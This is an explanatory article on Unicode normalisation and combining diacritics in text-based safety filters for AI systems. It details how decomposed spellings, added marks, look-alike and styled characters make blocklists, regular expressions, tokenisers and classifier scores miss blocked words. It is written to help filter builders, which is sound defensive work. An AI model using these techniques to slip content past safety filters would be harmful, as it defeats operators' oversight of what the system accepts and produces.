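# Combining diacritics and Unicode normalisation in text-based safety filters for AI systems

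## How can two strings that look identical be different?

A text-based safety filter is a program that checks the messages people send to an AI system, or the system's replies, and blocks those its operator does not allow. The simplest kind, a blocklist filter, searches text for listed words or patterns. Suppose the list contains the German word "schön" ("beautiful"), as a stand-in for a word an operator might want to block. Someone sends a message containing "schön", spelt correctly, and the filter passes it. This happens because Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of nearly all digital text, has two ways of writing ö. The list uses one and the message uses the other, so the two words look identical on screen but are stored differently.

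| Spelling | s | c | h | ö | n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character for ö: code points | U+0073 | U+0063 | U+0068 | U+00F6 | U+006E | 5 |
| One character for ö: bytes in UTF-8 | 73 | 63 | 68 | C3 B6 | 6E | 6 |
| Letter o plus a mark: code points | U+0073 | U+0063 | U+0068 | U+006F U+0308 | U+006E | 6 |
| Letter o plus a mark: bytes in UTF-8 | 73 | 63 | 68 | 6F CC 88 | 6E | 7 |

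A program that compares the two spellings from left to right matches s, c and h, then finds F6 in one string and 6F in the other. Because these values differ, the filter reports nothing.

### Code points, bytes and marks

A code point is the number that Unicode assigns to a character. People write it as U+ followed by hexadecimal (base-16) digits, in which A to F stand for ten to fifteen. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard on its design, gives the range as 0 to 10FFFF. That makes 1,114,112 code points, most of which have no character yet.

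Computers store text as bytes, so software needs an encoding, which is a rule for turning code points into bytes. UTF-8 is the usual one on the web. It uses one byte for each code point up to U+007F, which covers the unaccented English letters, digits, the space and common punctuation, and two to four bytes for each code point above that. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, the chapter with the formal rules, gives the bit patterns that produce the bytes in the table. For a code point between U+0080 and U+07FF, the first byte starts with the bits 110 and the second with 10, which leaves eleven bits for the number. In eleven bits, F6 is 00011110110. The first five go into the first byte, giving 11000011, or C3, and the last six go into the second, giving 10110110, or B6. The same procedure turns U+0308 into CC 88.

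Switching to another encoding would not help the filter, because the two spellings of schön already differ in their code points before they are encoded. In UTF-16, which uses 16-bit units, one spelling is five units long and the other is six.

A combining mark is a character that attaches to the character before it. U+0308, for example, is the combining diaeresis, so an o followed by U+0308 displays as "ö", and the sequence a, U+0308, u displays as "äu", not "aü". Unicode allows any combining mark after any base character and sets no limit on how many marks may follow one letter, although fonts display unusual combinations poorly. A precomposed character is a single code point for a letter together with its mark, such as ö at U+00F6. Text that stores the letter and mark separately is called decomposed.

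Unicode has both forms because older character sets already used both. The Unicode Consortium gives the examples of ISO/IEC 8859, a family of character sets that defines ä and ö as individual letters, and ISO 5426, a standard for library records that builds them from a letter and a diacritic. Both methods are valid, and either can store Swedish or French, although the two languages use the dots differently. Swedish counts ö as a separate letter and places it after z, while in French a diaeresis only tells the reader to pronounce the vowel separately.

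Combining marks suited Unicode's designers because they let people write new combinations, such as a linguist's unusual accented consonant, without waiting for a committee to approve a new character. But the designers also promised accurate conversion to and from the character sets in wide use as of May 1993. Many of those sets had a single code for ö, so Unicode included one too. The duplication is permanent because the Consortium's stability policy forbids removing a character, which would break existing text.

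### When Unicode counts two strings as the same

The standard treats both spellings of ö as correct and canonically equivalent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) explains that canonically equivalent spellings represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same when software displays them correctly.

The formal definition lets a program check this. Unicode publishes a table of decompositions, in which the entry for U+00F6 is the sequence U+006F U+0308. To decompose a string fully, a program replaces every character that has a canonical entry in the table, repeats this until no more replacements are possible, and then puts each run of combining marks into a fixed order. Two strings are canonically equivalent if their full decompositions are identical. For schön, the precomposed spelling decomposes into s, c, h, o, U+0308, n. The decomposed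 spelling is already that sequence, so the two strings are equivalent.

Canonical equivalence covers more than accents. A Korean syllable stored as one character is equivalent to the same syllable stored as its component letters, and the ohm sign is equivalent to the Greek capital omega. When a letter has one mark above and one below, the marks can be stored in either order and the results are equivalent, because neither mark affects the other's position.

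Canonical equivalence treats ö as the same as o plus U+0308, but not as the same as "oe" or a bare o. Germans who lack an ö key write "schoen" for "schön", and German sorting rules may file ö with oe, but an operator who wants the filter to catch "schoen" has to list it separately.

Under clause C6 of the standard, a program must not assume that two canonically equivalent sequences have different interpretations. The Unicode Consortium concludes that no program ever has to treat equivalent sequences differently, and that no program may rely on another to do so. Ideally, software would always interpret the two alike, but the commentary accepts reasonable exceptions, such as an editing mode that shows how the text is stored in memory. *Normalization*, the Unicode Consortium's page of questions and answers, advises programmers more bluntly that programs should always compare canonically equivalent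 strings as equal.

For a safety filter, the relevant part is the ban on relying on other programs to distinguish the two spellings. A filter that treats the two spellings of schön as different words would do little harm if everything downstream did the same. But they look the same on screen, people read them as the same word, and a language model may too.

Nothing enforces the requirement, and everyday programming tools differ in whether they follow it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Unicode, normalization and APFS* (2021), an explainer by a developer of Mac utilities, says that on Apple's systems the ordinary equality test in the Swift language should treat the two forms as equal, while the isEqual() test on Apple's older NSString type does not. Python 3 stores and compares strings as sequences of code points, so its ordinary equality test finds the two spellings of schön unequal.

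The usual remedy is normalisation, which rewrites text so that all equivalent sequences become one chosen sequence.

### Equivalent spellings, added marks and look-alikes

Discussions of Unicode and filters often confuse three situations that need different remedies. The table compares a letter on the blocklist with a letter in the incoming text.

| Case | Letter on the list | Letter in the text | Do they look the same? | Canonically equivalent? |
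|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent spelling | ö (U+00F6) | o + U+0308 | Yes | Yes |
| Added mark | o (U+006F) | o + U+0308 | No, the dots show | No |
| Look-alike | Latin o (U+006F) | Cyrillic о (U+043E) | Yes, in most fonts | No |

The two spellings of schön above are equivalent. The text contains the same word as the list, and the Unicode standard defines the rule that connects the two spellings.

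Adding a combining mark to a letter makes a different letter. The German word schon means "already", but putting U+0308 after the o gives schön, which means "beautiful", and Unicode treats the two vowels as different letters. The same sequence, o followed by U+0308, is also an equivalent spelling of the single character ö. Whether the text is an equivalent spelling of a listed word or a different word therefore depends on whether the list has ö or o, and nobody can tell which from the incoming text alone. Likewise, if someone adds a mark to a letter that has none in the listed word, a reader may still recognise the word, but under the standard the text now contains a different letter, and canonical normalisation will not restore the original. Deleting the marks would restore it, but would also turn every genuine schön into schon.

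A look-alike is a different character with a similar shape. Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron are hard or impossible to tell apart in most fonts. The Unicode Consortium keeps them separate because they belong to three scripts and because many older character sets already distinguished them. Canonical equivalence does not cross between these scripts. Cyrillic also has an ӧ, which decomposes into Cyrillic о and the same U+0308 that Latin uses. What looks like one letter can therefore be stored in four ways. The two Latin spellings are equivalent to each other, as are the two Cyrillic ones, but no Latin spelling is equivalent to a Cyrillic one.

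### Where decomposed text comes from

When someone sends schön in six code points, there is usually an ordinary explanation, even though it can look like an attempt to get past a filter.

File names are the best-documented source of such strings. HFS+, the file system that Macs used for many years, converted every name to decomposed form before storing it. The Eclectic Light Company gives the example of "Café". A Mac keyboard produces the precomposed é, so if a photo application saves the word in an image's description and also uses it as the file name, the two strings can differ even though the user typed the word once. APFS, the successor to HFS+, stores names as it receives them. Apple's 2018 developer document *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that APFS finds a file under either spelling by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the normalised name. The Finder, the Mac's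 file browser, still decomposes names, as the Unicode Consortium points out. The version-control program Git has a Mac-only setting, core.precomposeUnicode, that reverses the decomposition of file names.

Apple's own software has had the same kind of failure as the blocklist filter. In iOS 10.3, APFS treated the two spellings as different filenames, and Apple warned developers that a program that created a file under one spelling and tried to open it under the other might get a "File Not Found" error. This could happen without any attack, because two pieces of software had encoded é differently and APFS compared the names without normalising them.

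Keyboards usually don't cause this problem, since the common European layouts produce precomposed letters. But the standard Vietnamese layout on Windows enters a tone mark as a separate combining character after the vowel, following an older Windows character set for Vietnamese that worked the same way.

Text extracted from documents is less predictable. A PDF file records which shapes to draw and where, and some typesetting software, including older LaTeX set-ups, draws ö as an o with a separate pair of dots. The extraction program then has to infer the letter. It may output U+00F6, or o followed by U+0308. It may also leave a free-standing diaeresis (U+00A8) beside the o, a sequence that is not canonically equivalent to ö.

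The Unicode Consortium describes text outside the composed form as rare, and much of the text on the internet already uses precomposed characters wherever they exist. A test set copied from ordinary web pages may therefore contain no decomposed letters, so a filter can pass every test and still mishandle them. When decomposed text does appear in live traffic, it is weak evidence of bad intent, because a Mac user who pastes in a list of file names will produce it without knowing.

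### The parts of a filtered AI system

The blocklist filter is seldom the only check between a user and a language model. It typically runs first, because searching for listed words is fast and takes little computation. A safety classifier, a trained model that scores text as allowed or disallowed, may then assess the whole message, including wording that no list anticipates. If the message passes, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, the numbered units that the language model processes. Many safety classifiers are themselves language models, and their tokenisers may split the same message differently. The main model then writes a reply, which may be a refusal, since developers train models to decline certain requests even when the filters let them through. Finally, an output filter, which can be a blocklist, a classifier or both, checks the reply before the user sees it. The spelling of any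 ö in that reply depends on which tokens the model generates.

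## How does normalisation reduce equivalent strings to one?

Once a program has normalised two strings, a filter can compare them with an ordinary equality test. Unicode Standard Annex #15 explains the rules for four normalisation forms. The usual choice for general text is NFC, which uses precomposed characters where possible. To produce NFC, a program fully decomposes the string, sorts the combining marks, and then recombines letters and marks.

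If the ö in schön is stored as o followed by U+0308, the first two steps change nothing and the third joins the pair into U+00F6. If it is already stored as U+00F6, the program splits it into that pair and joins them again. The splitting is unnecessary when each letter has only one mark, but it becomes useful when a letter has two.

### A worked example with two marks

Unicode has one character for ö and another for ọ (U+1ECD), but none for an o with both a diaeresis above and a dot below. That leaves four ways to store that letter.

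| Spelling received | After decomposition | After sorting | After recomposition (NFC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+00F6 U+0323 (ö, dot below) | U+006F U+0308 U+0323 | U+006F U+0323 U+0308 | U+1ECD U+0308 |
| U+1ECD U+0308 (ọ, diaeresis) | U+006F U+0323 U+0308 | U+006F U+0323 U+0308 | U+1ECD U+0308 |
| U+006F U+0308 U+0323 (o, diaeresis, dot below) | U+006F U+0308 U+0323 | U+006F U+0323 U+0308 | U+1ECD U+0308 |
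| U+006F U+0323 U+0308 (o, dot below, diaeresis) | U+006F U+0323 U+0308 | U+006F U+0323 U+0308 | U+1ECD U+0308 |

**Decomposition.** The program decomposes ọ in the same way as ö, producing U+006F U+0323. UnicodeFYI, a character reference site, lists the same decomposition. Some characters need more than one lookup. For example, the program first splits ȫ (U+022B) into ö and a macron, then splits the ö.

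The program sorts combining marks by their canonical combining class, a number from 0 to 254 that every code point has. Letters, digits and spaces have class 0, and the standard calls any code point of class 0 a starter. Ordinary marks above a letter have class 230, and ordinary marks below it have class 220. The program compares neighbouring code points and swaps them if the first has a higher class than the second, unless the second is a starter. It repeats this until there are no pairs left to swap. In the first and third rows, a diaeresis (230) comes before a dot below (220), so the program swaps them, and all four strings are then identical.

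**Recomposition.** The program moves through the string from left to right. For each character, it finds the nearest starter to the left and checks whether Unicode has a precomposed character for the pair. The dot below comes first, and Unicode has a character for o with a dot below, so the program replaces the two with ọ (U+1ECD). When it reaches the diaeresis, the nearest starter is now ọ. Unicode has no character for ọ with a diaeresis, so the mark stays as a separate character.

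The result contains no U+00F6, although ö is by far the more common letter and one of the inputs began with it. The dot below combined with the o first because it has the lower combining class. A program that skipped decomposition and only joined the pairs it found in the input would have left the first two rows unchanged, and the comparison would have failed.

### Why some marks keep their order

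The diaeresis and the acute accent both sit above the letter and have combining class 230, so normalisation never swaps them. An o followed by a diaeresis and an acute becomes U+00F6 U+0301 in NFC, while an o followed by an acute and a diaeresis becomes U+00F3 U+0308, which is ó with a diaeresis on top.

This is deliberate, because the order of marks on the same side of a letter affects how the letter looks. The marks normally stack outwards in the order the text stores them, so the dots are next to the o in the first string and the accent is next to it in the second. With one mark above the letter and one below, the order makes no visible difference.

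The standard uses a blocking rule to preserve the same distinction during recomposition. A character between a starter and a later mark blocks that mark if its class is 0 or at least as high as the mark's own. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a z followed by a short stroke through the letter, a cedilla, a diaeresis below and an acute accent. Of these marks, only the acute has a precomposed form with z. The other three have classes below the acute's 230, so they don't block it, and recomposition produces ź followed by those three marks.

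When an o is followed by an overline (U+0305) and then a diaeresis, the o and the diaeresis don't combine into ö. Unicode has no precomposed o with an overline, so the overline remains a separate character, and it blocks the diaeresis because both marks have combining class 230. Composing ö here would move the dots from above the overline to below it. A starter such as n also blocks composition, so a diaeresis after the n in "schon" can't combine with the o.

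The classes only roughly model how marks behave. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that some Hebrew and Arabic marks may interact typographically even when their classes differ. The sorted order also isn't always the one a linguist would choose. These limitations matter to font designers, but a filter only needs the marks in equivalent strings to end up in the same order, which sorting ensures.

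### Characters that recomposition never produces

Recomposition doesn't restore every character that decomposition took apart. Unicode has a list of composition exclusions, which are precomposed characters that never appear in normalised text of any form. For example, the Devanagari letter qa (U+0958) decomposes into the letter ka and a dot (U+0915 U+093C), and remains two code points even in NFC. The list also includes certain other characters in Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew.

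Unicode also excludes some characters from recomposition because they duplicate others. The Angstrom sign (U+212B), a unit symbol, maps to the letter Å (U+00C5), which decomposes into A and a combining ring. If recomposition could produce either character, equivalent strings might normalise to different results, so Unicode allows only the letter. For the same reason, normalisation replaces the ohm sign with omega and the kelvin sign with K. Unicode also excludes a few characters whose decompositions begin with a combining mark.

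The remaining exclusions keep existing text normalised. Suppose Unicode added a precomposed Q with a caron, an example the Unicode Consortium uses. Existing documents store that letter as Q plus a combining caron, which is correct NFC today. If normalisation began to join the pair into the new character, those documents would no longer be normalised. The Consortium avoids this by fixing the set of compositions as of version 3.1 of the standard, apart from narrow cases in which at least one of the two parts is new.

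Because of these exclusions, U+0958 never survives normalisation, so a blocklist entry containing it can't match any normalised message. The operator has to normalise the blocklist in the same way as the messages. NFC can also make a string longer. For example, it turns U+FB2C, the Hebrew letter shin with two points, from one code point into three.

### Korean syllables

Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks. The letters for h, a and n, for example, form the syllable 한, "han". Unicode has code points for the individual letters, called jamo, and another 11,172 for complete syllables. The Unicode Consortium says that the syllables are the main characters in use, and that software treats them as precomposed sequences when it normalises text.

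Unlike ö, these characters need no individual table entries, because arithmetic connects them to their parts. A modern syllable has one of 19 first consonants, one of 21 vowels, and either one of 27 final consonants or none, which makes 28 possible endings. The product of 19, 21 and 28 is 11,172. The syllables fill an unbroken range starting at U+AC00, so if a program counts each kind of letter from zero, with final 0 meaning no final consonant, it can calculate the code point:

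syllable = AC00 + (first consonant × 21 + vowel) × 28 + final

For 한, the first consonant is number 18, the vowel number 0 and the final number 4, which gives (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 10,588. Adding AC00 (44,032 in decimal) gives 54,620, or D55C in hexadecimal, the code point of 한. To decompose the syllable, the program works backwards. Dividing 10,588 by 588 (21 × 28) gives 18 and a remainder of 4, and dividing the remainder by 28 gives vowel 0 and final 4. These numbers correspond to the jamo U+1112, U+1161 and U+11AB.

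A program must also join a partly composed syllable, such as 하 ("ha", U+D558), to the final n that follows it. Otherwise it would not match this third spelling of 한 with the other two.

A filter that skips normalisation misses more blocked words in Korean than in German. Decomposition changes only a few letters in a German sentence, and most words on a German blocklist contain none of them, but it changes every modern Korean syllable. If a user pastes in file names that the Mac's Finder has decomposed, a filter with an ordinary Korean blocklist and no normalisation will miss every blocked word in them.

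### The four forms

NFC and NFD both use canonical equivalence. NFD stops after sorting, while NFC goes on to recompose. The other two forms, NFKD and NFKC, use compatibility equivalence, a looser relation under which variants such as full-width and ordinary letters also count as equivalent. Their first step replaces these variants too, but sorting and recomposition work the same way. The K stands for "compatibility" because C already stood for "composition".

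| Character | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ö (U+00F6) | U+00F6 | U+006F U+0308 | U+00F6 | U+006F U+0308 |
| Letter Å (U+00C5) | U+00C5 | U+0041 U+030A | U+00C5 | U+0041 U+030A |
| Angstrom sign (U+212B) | U+00C5 | U+0041 U+030A | U+00C5 | U+0041 U+030A |
| Ligature ﬃ (U+FB03) | U+FB03 | U+FB03 | U+0066 U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0066 U+0069 |
| Full-width ｏ (U+FF4F) | U+FF4F | U+FF4F | U+006F | U+006F |
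| Superscript ² (U+00B2) | U+00B2 | U+00B2 | U+0032 | U+0032 |

The first three rows involve only canonical equivalence, so NFKC gives the same result as NFC, and NFKD the same as NFD. The last three involve only compatibility equivalence, so NFC and NFD leave the characters unchanged. According to the Unicode Consortium, only three characters in the standard have a different result in every column. One is ẛ (U+1E9B), the old long s with a dot above. It is unchanged in NFC and becomes a long s plus a dot in NFD, a dotted ordinary s (U+1E61) in NFKC, and an ordinary s plus a dot in NFKD.

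Compatibility replacement works in one direction. NFKC turns the ligature in "oﬃce" into f, f and i, but no normalisation form turns the letters of an ordinary "office" into a ligature. NFKC does recombine letters with their accents after replacing a variant, so a full-width o followed by U+0308 becomes an ordinary ö.

A filter that compares whole strings can use either NFC or NFD, provided that it normalises its list and the text the same way. NFD is riskier for a filter that searches for a word inside a longer text, because an unaccented word can match an accented one. In NFD, "resumé" ends in a plain e followed by a combining accent, so a simple search for "resume" matches it. In NFC, the final é is a single character, so the same search finds no match. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text, partly because it is more compatible with text converted from older character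 sets.

### What a filter can rely on

If two strings are canonically equivalent, NFC gives both the same sequence of code points, and so does NFD. The converse also holds, because each step replaces text only with canonically equivalent text. Normalising to NFC or NFD therefore can't make two different words match, such as schön and schon. NFKC and NFKD give the same guarantee for compatibility-equivalent strings, which are a much larger group.

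Repeating the same normalisation has no further effect, a property known as idempotence. A developer who doesn't know whether an earlier component has normalised the text can therefore safely do it again. The result of combining different forms is also predictable. NFC after NFD gives the same result as NFC alone, but NFC after NFKC gives the same result as NFKC alone, because NFC can't restore distinctions that NFKC has removed.

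These guarantees cover only normalisation itself. Many filters also ignore capitals, usually by case folding, which converts letters to a common case. The Unicode Consortium warns that folding doesn't preserve normalised forms. The letter ǰ (U+01F0) is in NFC, but full case folding turns it into j plus a combining caron, which is not in NFC. The order of steps also matters with NFKC. The superscript capital ᴮ (U+1D2E) has no lower-case counterpart, so a program that lower-cases text and then applies NFKC produces B on the first pass and b on the second. A filter that folds case should normalise the result afterwards, and its developer should check that a second pass through the whole sequence changes nothing. For comparing identifiers such as user names, Unicode also defines a combined operation, NFKC_Casefold, which removes many invisible characters too.

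A policy in force since Unicode 4.1 also guarantees that a string normalises to the same result in every version that assigns all its characters, so an operator can store a normalised blocklist and use it for years. The guarantee covers the mappings in the tables above, so version 18.0 of the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard* (2026) did not change them when it came out in September 2026.

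Unassigned code points are the exception, because a program built for an older version gives them class 0 and no decomposition. It therefore leaves a new character untouched even if the newer standard decomposes it. This can happen during routine updates. ICU, a widely used library for international text, moved to Unicode 18 on 27 October 2026 (Unicode Consortium, 2026), about six weeks after the standard came out. Two components with different library versions could normalise new characters differently in that period, and for longer if one of them isn't updated. A system that needs strict agreement can use the annex's Normalization Process for Stabilized Strings, which stops with an error when it meets a code point that is unassigned in its version.

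The guarantee also holds only for software that follows the rules. Unicode 16.0 added a few characters, in scripts such as Kirat Rai and Gurung Khema, that can change when certain other characters come directly before them. According to the Unicode Consortium, software that takes shortcuts based on how characters in earlier versions behaved may normalise these wrongly. A tested library is therefore a safer choice for a filter than a normaliser written from scratch.

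Speed is seldom a reason to skip normalisation. NFC never changes text made up only of code points up to U+00FF, a range that covers English and most German. For other text, a Unicode property marks each code point Yes, No or Maybe, according to whether it can occur in NFC. The value is Yes for ö, No for the ohm sign and Maybe for U+0308, which may need to combine with the letter before it. A quick pass over these values shows whether most strings are already in NFC, and a program needs to run the full check only on the few that remain uncertain.

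Normalisation can lengthen a string. NFC can make it at most three times as long, but NFKC can expand it much more. For example, NFKC expands the Arabic character U+FDFA, which encodes an entire phrase as one code point, to 18 code points, or from 3 bytes to 33 in UTF-8. A filter that enforces a length limit before normalising may therefore end up with much more text than the limit allows.

### Joining two normalised strings

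In all four forms, joining two normalised strings can produce a string that is not normalised. Suppose one string is "scho" and the next is U+0308 followed by n. Each is in NFC on its own, since the first contains no marks and the second has no letter before its mark. The joined string contains o followed by U+0308, which NFC would replace with ö. A program that normalised the two strings separately, but not the joined string, would fail to match it to schön on its list.

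Joining two NFD strings can also produce a string that is not in NFD, because the combining marks may be out of order. If one string ends in an a with a circumflex and the next begins with a dot below, the joined string has a mark of class 230 before one of class 220, and the program has to sort the marks again.

Software often joins strings, for example when it inserts a user's name into a prompt template or assembles a model's reply from pieces as they arrive. Streamed text brings further difficulties, but in the simple case the program only has to renormalise a short stretch around the join. It finds the last character in the first string that is a starter with the quick-check value Yes, finds the first such character in the second string, and normalises the text from the former up to but not including the latter. For schön, that means only the o and the diaeresis. Cutting a normalised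 string requires no such repair, because any part of it is itself normalised.

### What NFKC discards

NFKC helps a filter catch more, because a single blocklist entry can match a word in ordinary letters, full-width letters or letters from the mathematical alphabets. But the Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting everything to capitals, which helps to identify a word but alters the text.

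NFKC sometimes changes the meaning of text. It turns 10² into 102, the Spanish "5º" ("fifth") into "5o", and 2¼ into 21⁄4, which reads as twenty-one quarters. A physicist may use a script ℋ and a plain H for different quantities in the same formula, but NFKC turns both into H. It also merges half-width and full-width katakana, so old data from Japanese character sets that distinguish them can't be converted back exactly.

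Compatibility mappings can also work against a filter. Some PDF extraction leaves a free-standing diaeresis (U+00A8) beside an o, and NFKC replaces it with a space followed by U+0308. This puts a space in the middle of a damaged "schön" instead of repairing it. NFKC also doesn't merge look-alike letters from different scripts.

Because of these losses, the Unicode Consortium recommends NFKC mainly for identifiers, especially where security is a concern. A user name seldom needs a superscript, and two accounts that differ only in the width of their letters are easy to confuse. Messages to an AI system are arbitrary text, so the warning applies in full if the filter passes the normalised version to the model. However, the Consortium also accepts NFKC for loose matching, and a filter can search an NFKC copy and leave the original unchanged. The model then receives the user's 10² intact, though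 the filter will occasionally produce a false match when two expressions differ only in a distinction that NFKC removes.

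## Which parts of an AI safety filter notice the difference?

Several components of a filtered AI system process the same message, and each compares text in its own way. When the decomposed schön reaches a system that doesn't normalise, a blocklist filter misses it, and one that uses regular expressions may also cut the word in two. A safety classifier still produces a score, but it may differ from the score for the usual spelling by an amount that depends partly on the classifier's tokeniser.

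### Exact matching and hashing

Many filters with thousands of entries split the message into words and look each word up in a hash table, which uses a number computed from the word's bytes to find where a matching entry would be. The six bytes of one spelling and the seven bytes of the other generally give unrelated numbers, so the lookup finds nothing. Other filters compile the whole list into one search structure and scan the message once. This is faster than checking each entry in turn, but it compares the same stored values and so misses the same word.

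Some systems also store hashes of messages they have blocked, so they can reject repeats immediately. A decomposed copy has a different hash, so the system has to assess it from scratch.

Allowing for typing errors doesn't reliably help a filter match composed and decomposed spellings. A tolerant filter usually counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two words. Changing the composed schön to the decomposed one takes two edits, replacing ö with o and inserting U+0308, while changing it to schon takes only one. If the composed schön ("beautiful") is on the blocklist, a filter that allows one edit will therefore block schon ("already") but miss the decomposed schön.

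### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a search pattern that can describe many strings. Filters often use `\b`, which matches a word boundary, a position between a word character and something else. The pattern `\bschön\b` matches schön but not schöner.

Regex engines differ on whether a combining mark is a word character. The documentation of Python's standard `re` module defines word characters as the underscore and any character that Python counts as a letter or digit. U+0308 is none of these, so Python finds a word boundary between the o and its dots, and another between the dots and the n. Programmers often use the pattern `\w+` to split a message into words. It returns "schön" for the composed spelling, but "scho" and "n" for the decomposed one. Adding the decomposed spelling to the list would not help a filter that works this way, because the splitting step never produces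 the whole word.

The false boundary can also cause a false match. In Python, the word boundaries in `\bresume\b` don't stop it from matching a decomposed "resumé", because the engine finds a boundary between the final e and its accent.

Unicode Technical Standard #18, which covers regular expressions, counts marks as word characters and specifies that a word boundary should never separate a nonspacing mark, such as U+0308, from its base letter. Rust's regex library follows this definition. JavaScript is further from it than Python, because its `\w` matches only unaccented English letters, digits and the underscore, so even the composed schön splits into "sch" and "n".

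Normalising to NFC solves the problem in Python for ö, but not for letters that have no precomposed form. The Yoruba word ọ̀rẹ́ ("friend") contains two such letters. Its NFC form keeps the grave accent after ọ and the acute after ẹ as separate characters, so Python's `\w+` returns "ọ" and "rẹ". Python also splits Hindi words, because Unicode classes Hindi vowel signs as marks. An operator who filters these languages needs a regex engine that follows the Unicode definition, or a separate word-splitting library.

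Patterns can also go wrong if their author pastes in a decomposed ö. Square brackets mean "any one of these characters", so `sch[ö]n` with a decomposed ö matches either an o or a bare U+0308 in the fourth position. It therefore matches schon but neither spelling of schön. A plus sign means "one or more of the preceding character", so `schö+n`, written to catch a drawn-out "schööön", matches a single o followed by one or more U+0308 characters. Normalising the pattern to NFC before compiling it fixes both problems.

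### How a tokeniser cuts the two spellings

A safety classifier's tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The classifier then looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token and bases all its later computation on those vectors.

Most current tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). In the byte-level version, the vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. A training program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring entries in a large body of text, adds the pair as a new entry, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. To process new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. Frequent strings become one token, while rare strings stay in pieces, if necessary as single bytes.

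The bytes C3 B6, which encode ö, are common in German, Swedish and Turkish, so a multilingual tokeniser will usually have merged them into one token, perhaps with neighbouring bytes. The bytes CC 88, which encode the combining diaeresis U+0308, are much rarer because most web text uses the composed form. A tokeniser may therefore represent the composed spelling of schön as one or two tokens, and the decomposed spelling as "scho", two single bytes and "n".

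If a tokeniser is trained on unnormalised text, its vocabulary can also contain two entries that both display as "é", as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite*, a comparison of 14 tokenisers. The model then learns a separate vector for each entry, and the two vectors may not be similar.

Most BPE tokenisers also split the text with a regular expression before they merge anything, and no merge can cross a split. The patterns are public for many models. OpenTransformer's *llama-vocab.cpp*, a copy of the tokeniser code from the program llama.cpp, collects several dozen. Applied to the two spellings of schön, some of them give these pieces:

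| Pattern | Composed | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | schön | scho / U+0308 / n |
| Llama 3 and Qwen 2 | schön | scho / U+0308 n |
| GPT-4o, original | schön | one piece |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3.5 | schön | one piece |

The difference comes from how each pattern defines a word. The GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 patterns match runs of letters, and Unicode doesn't class the combining dots (U+0308) as a letter. The Llama 3 pattern also allows one non-letter before a run, which normally keeps a space with the word after it. In the decomposed schön, that non-letter is the dots, so the pattern groups them with the n. Llama 3 therefore needs at least two tokens for this spelling and GPT-2 at least three, however large their vocabularies are. The patterns in the last two rows match letters and marks together, so they don't split the word.

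In Korean, by contrast, none of these patterns splits a decomposed syllable, because Unicode classes the separate jamo as letters. But each jamo takes three bytes in UTF-8, so 한 grows from three bytes to nine, and the tokeniser probably has few merges for these sequences.

Older WordPiece tokenisers, which Google's BERT models use, replace a whole word with a marker for unknown text if they cannot build it from their vocabulary. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, multilingual BERT's tokeniser does this to the correctly spelt Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's"), although it can split the misspelling "inekin" into known pieces.

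### From different tokens to a different score

A blocklist filter either finds a word or doesn't, but a classifier gives a degree. Many classifiers that developers build from language models answer a question such as "Does this message break the policy?", and the software reads off how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". If the model's raw values for the two answers are y and n, the score is

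score = 1 / (1 + e^(n − y))

Suppose y exceeds n by 2 for a message that contains schön in its usual form. The score is then 0.88, and a filter with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the message. If the unfamiliar tokens of the other form reduce the gap to 1, the score falls to 0.73 and the message passes. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would block both versions. The unfamiliar tokens can also raise the score, because a classifier may have learned to treat odd character sequences as suspicious.

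The effect also depends on how much of the message is decomposed. A classifier can still use the other words in a long German paragraph when only one is decomposed, but decomposing a Korean message leaves almost no words intact. An operator who tests a classifier by altering one word in a long English prompt will therefore see a smaller effect than some users cause by accident.

### What TokSuite measured

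Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokeniser, to find out how much it matters. The models share the same architecture and have about a billion parameters each, not counting token vectors. Tokens that occur in several vocabularies started with the same vector in each of those models. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

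The benchmark has about 5,000 multiple-choice items. Native speakers made most of them by translating 40 easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and then altering the translations in ways that occur in real text. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 90% correct to 45% is a drop of 50%.

Ten of the 14 tokenisers apply no Unicode normalisation: those of GPT-4o, GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3, BLOOM, ByT5, multilingual BERT, Mistral's Tekken and Comma. Qwen 3 and Aya use NFC, TokenMonster uses NFD, and XGLM uses NFKC. The table shows the drops for some of them.

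| Tokeniser | Normalisation | Optional marks (Farsi and Pinyin) | Marks added to English | Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 51% | 57% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 | None | 55% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | None | 42% | 69% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 | NFC | 42% | 58% | 57% |
| Aya | NFC | 46% | 66% | 58% |
| TokenMonster | NFD | 33% | 60% | 51% |
| XGLM | NFKC | 49% | 63% | 11% |
| Average of all 14 | | 44% | 60% | 53% |

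The clearest result is in the last column, "Unicode styling", where XGLM lost 11% and every other model lost more than half. Here the question is written in full-width, script, circled, superscript or similar characters, which NFKC turns back into ordinary letters. The drawback is that XGLM's tokeniser cannot represent or produce such characters even when a user wants them.

NFKC gave no such protection when the researchers added marks to English letters, because no normalisation form removes added marks. XGLM lost 63%, slightly more than the average.

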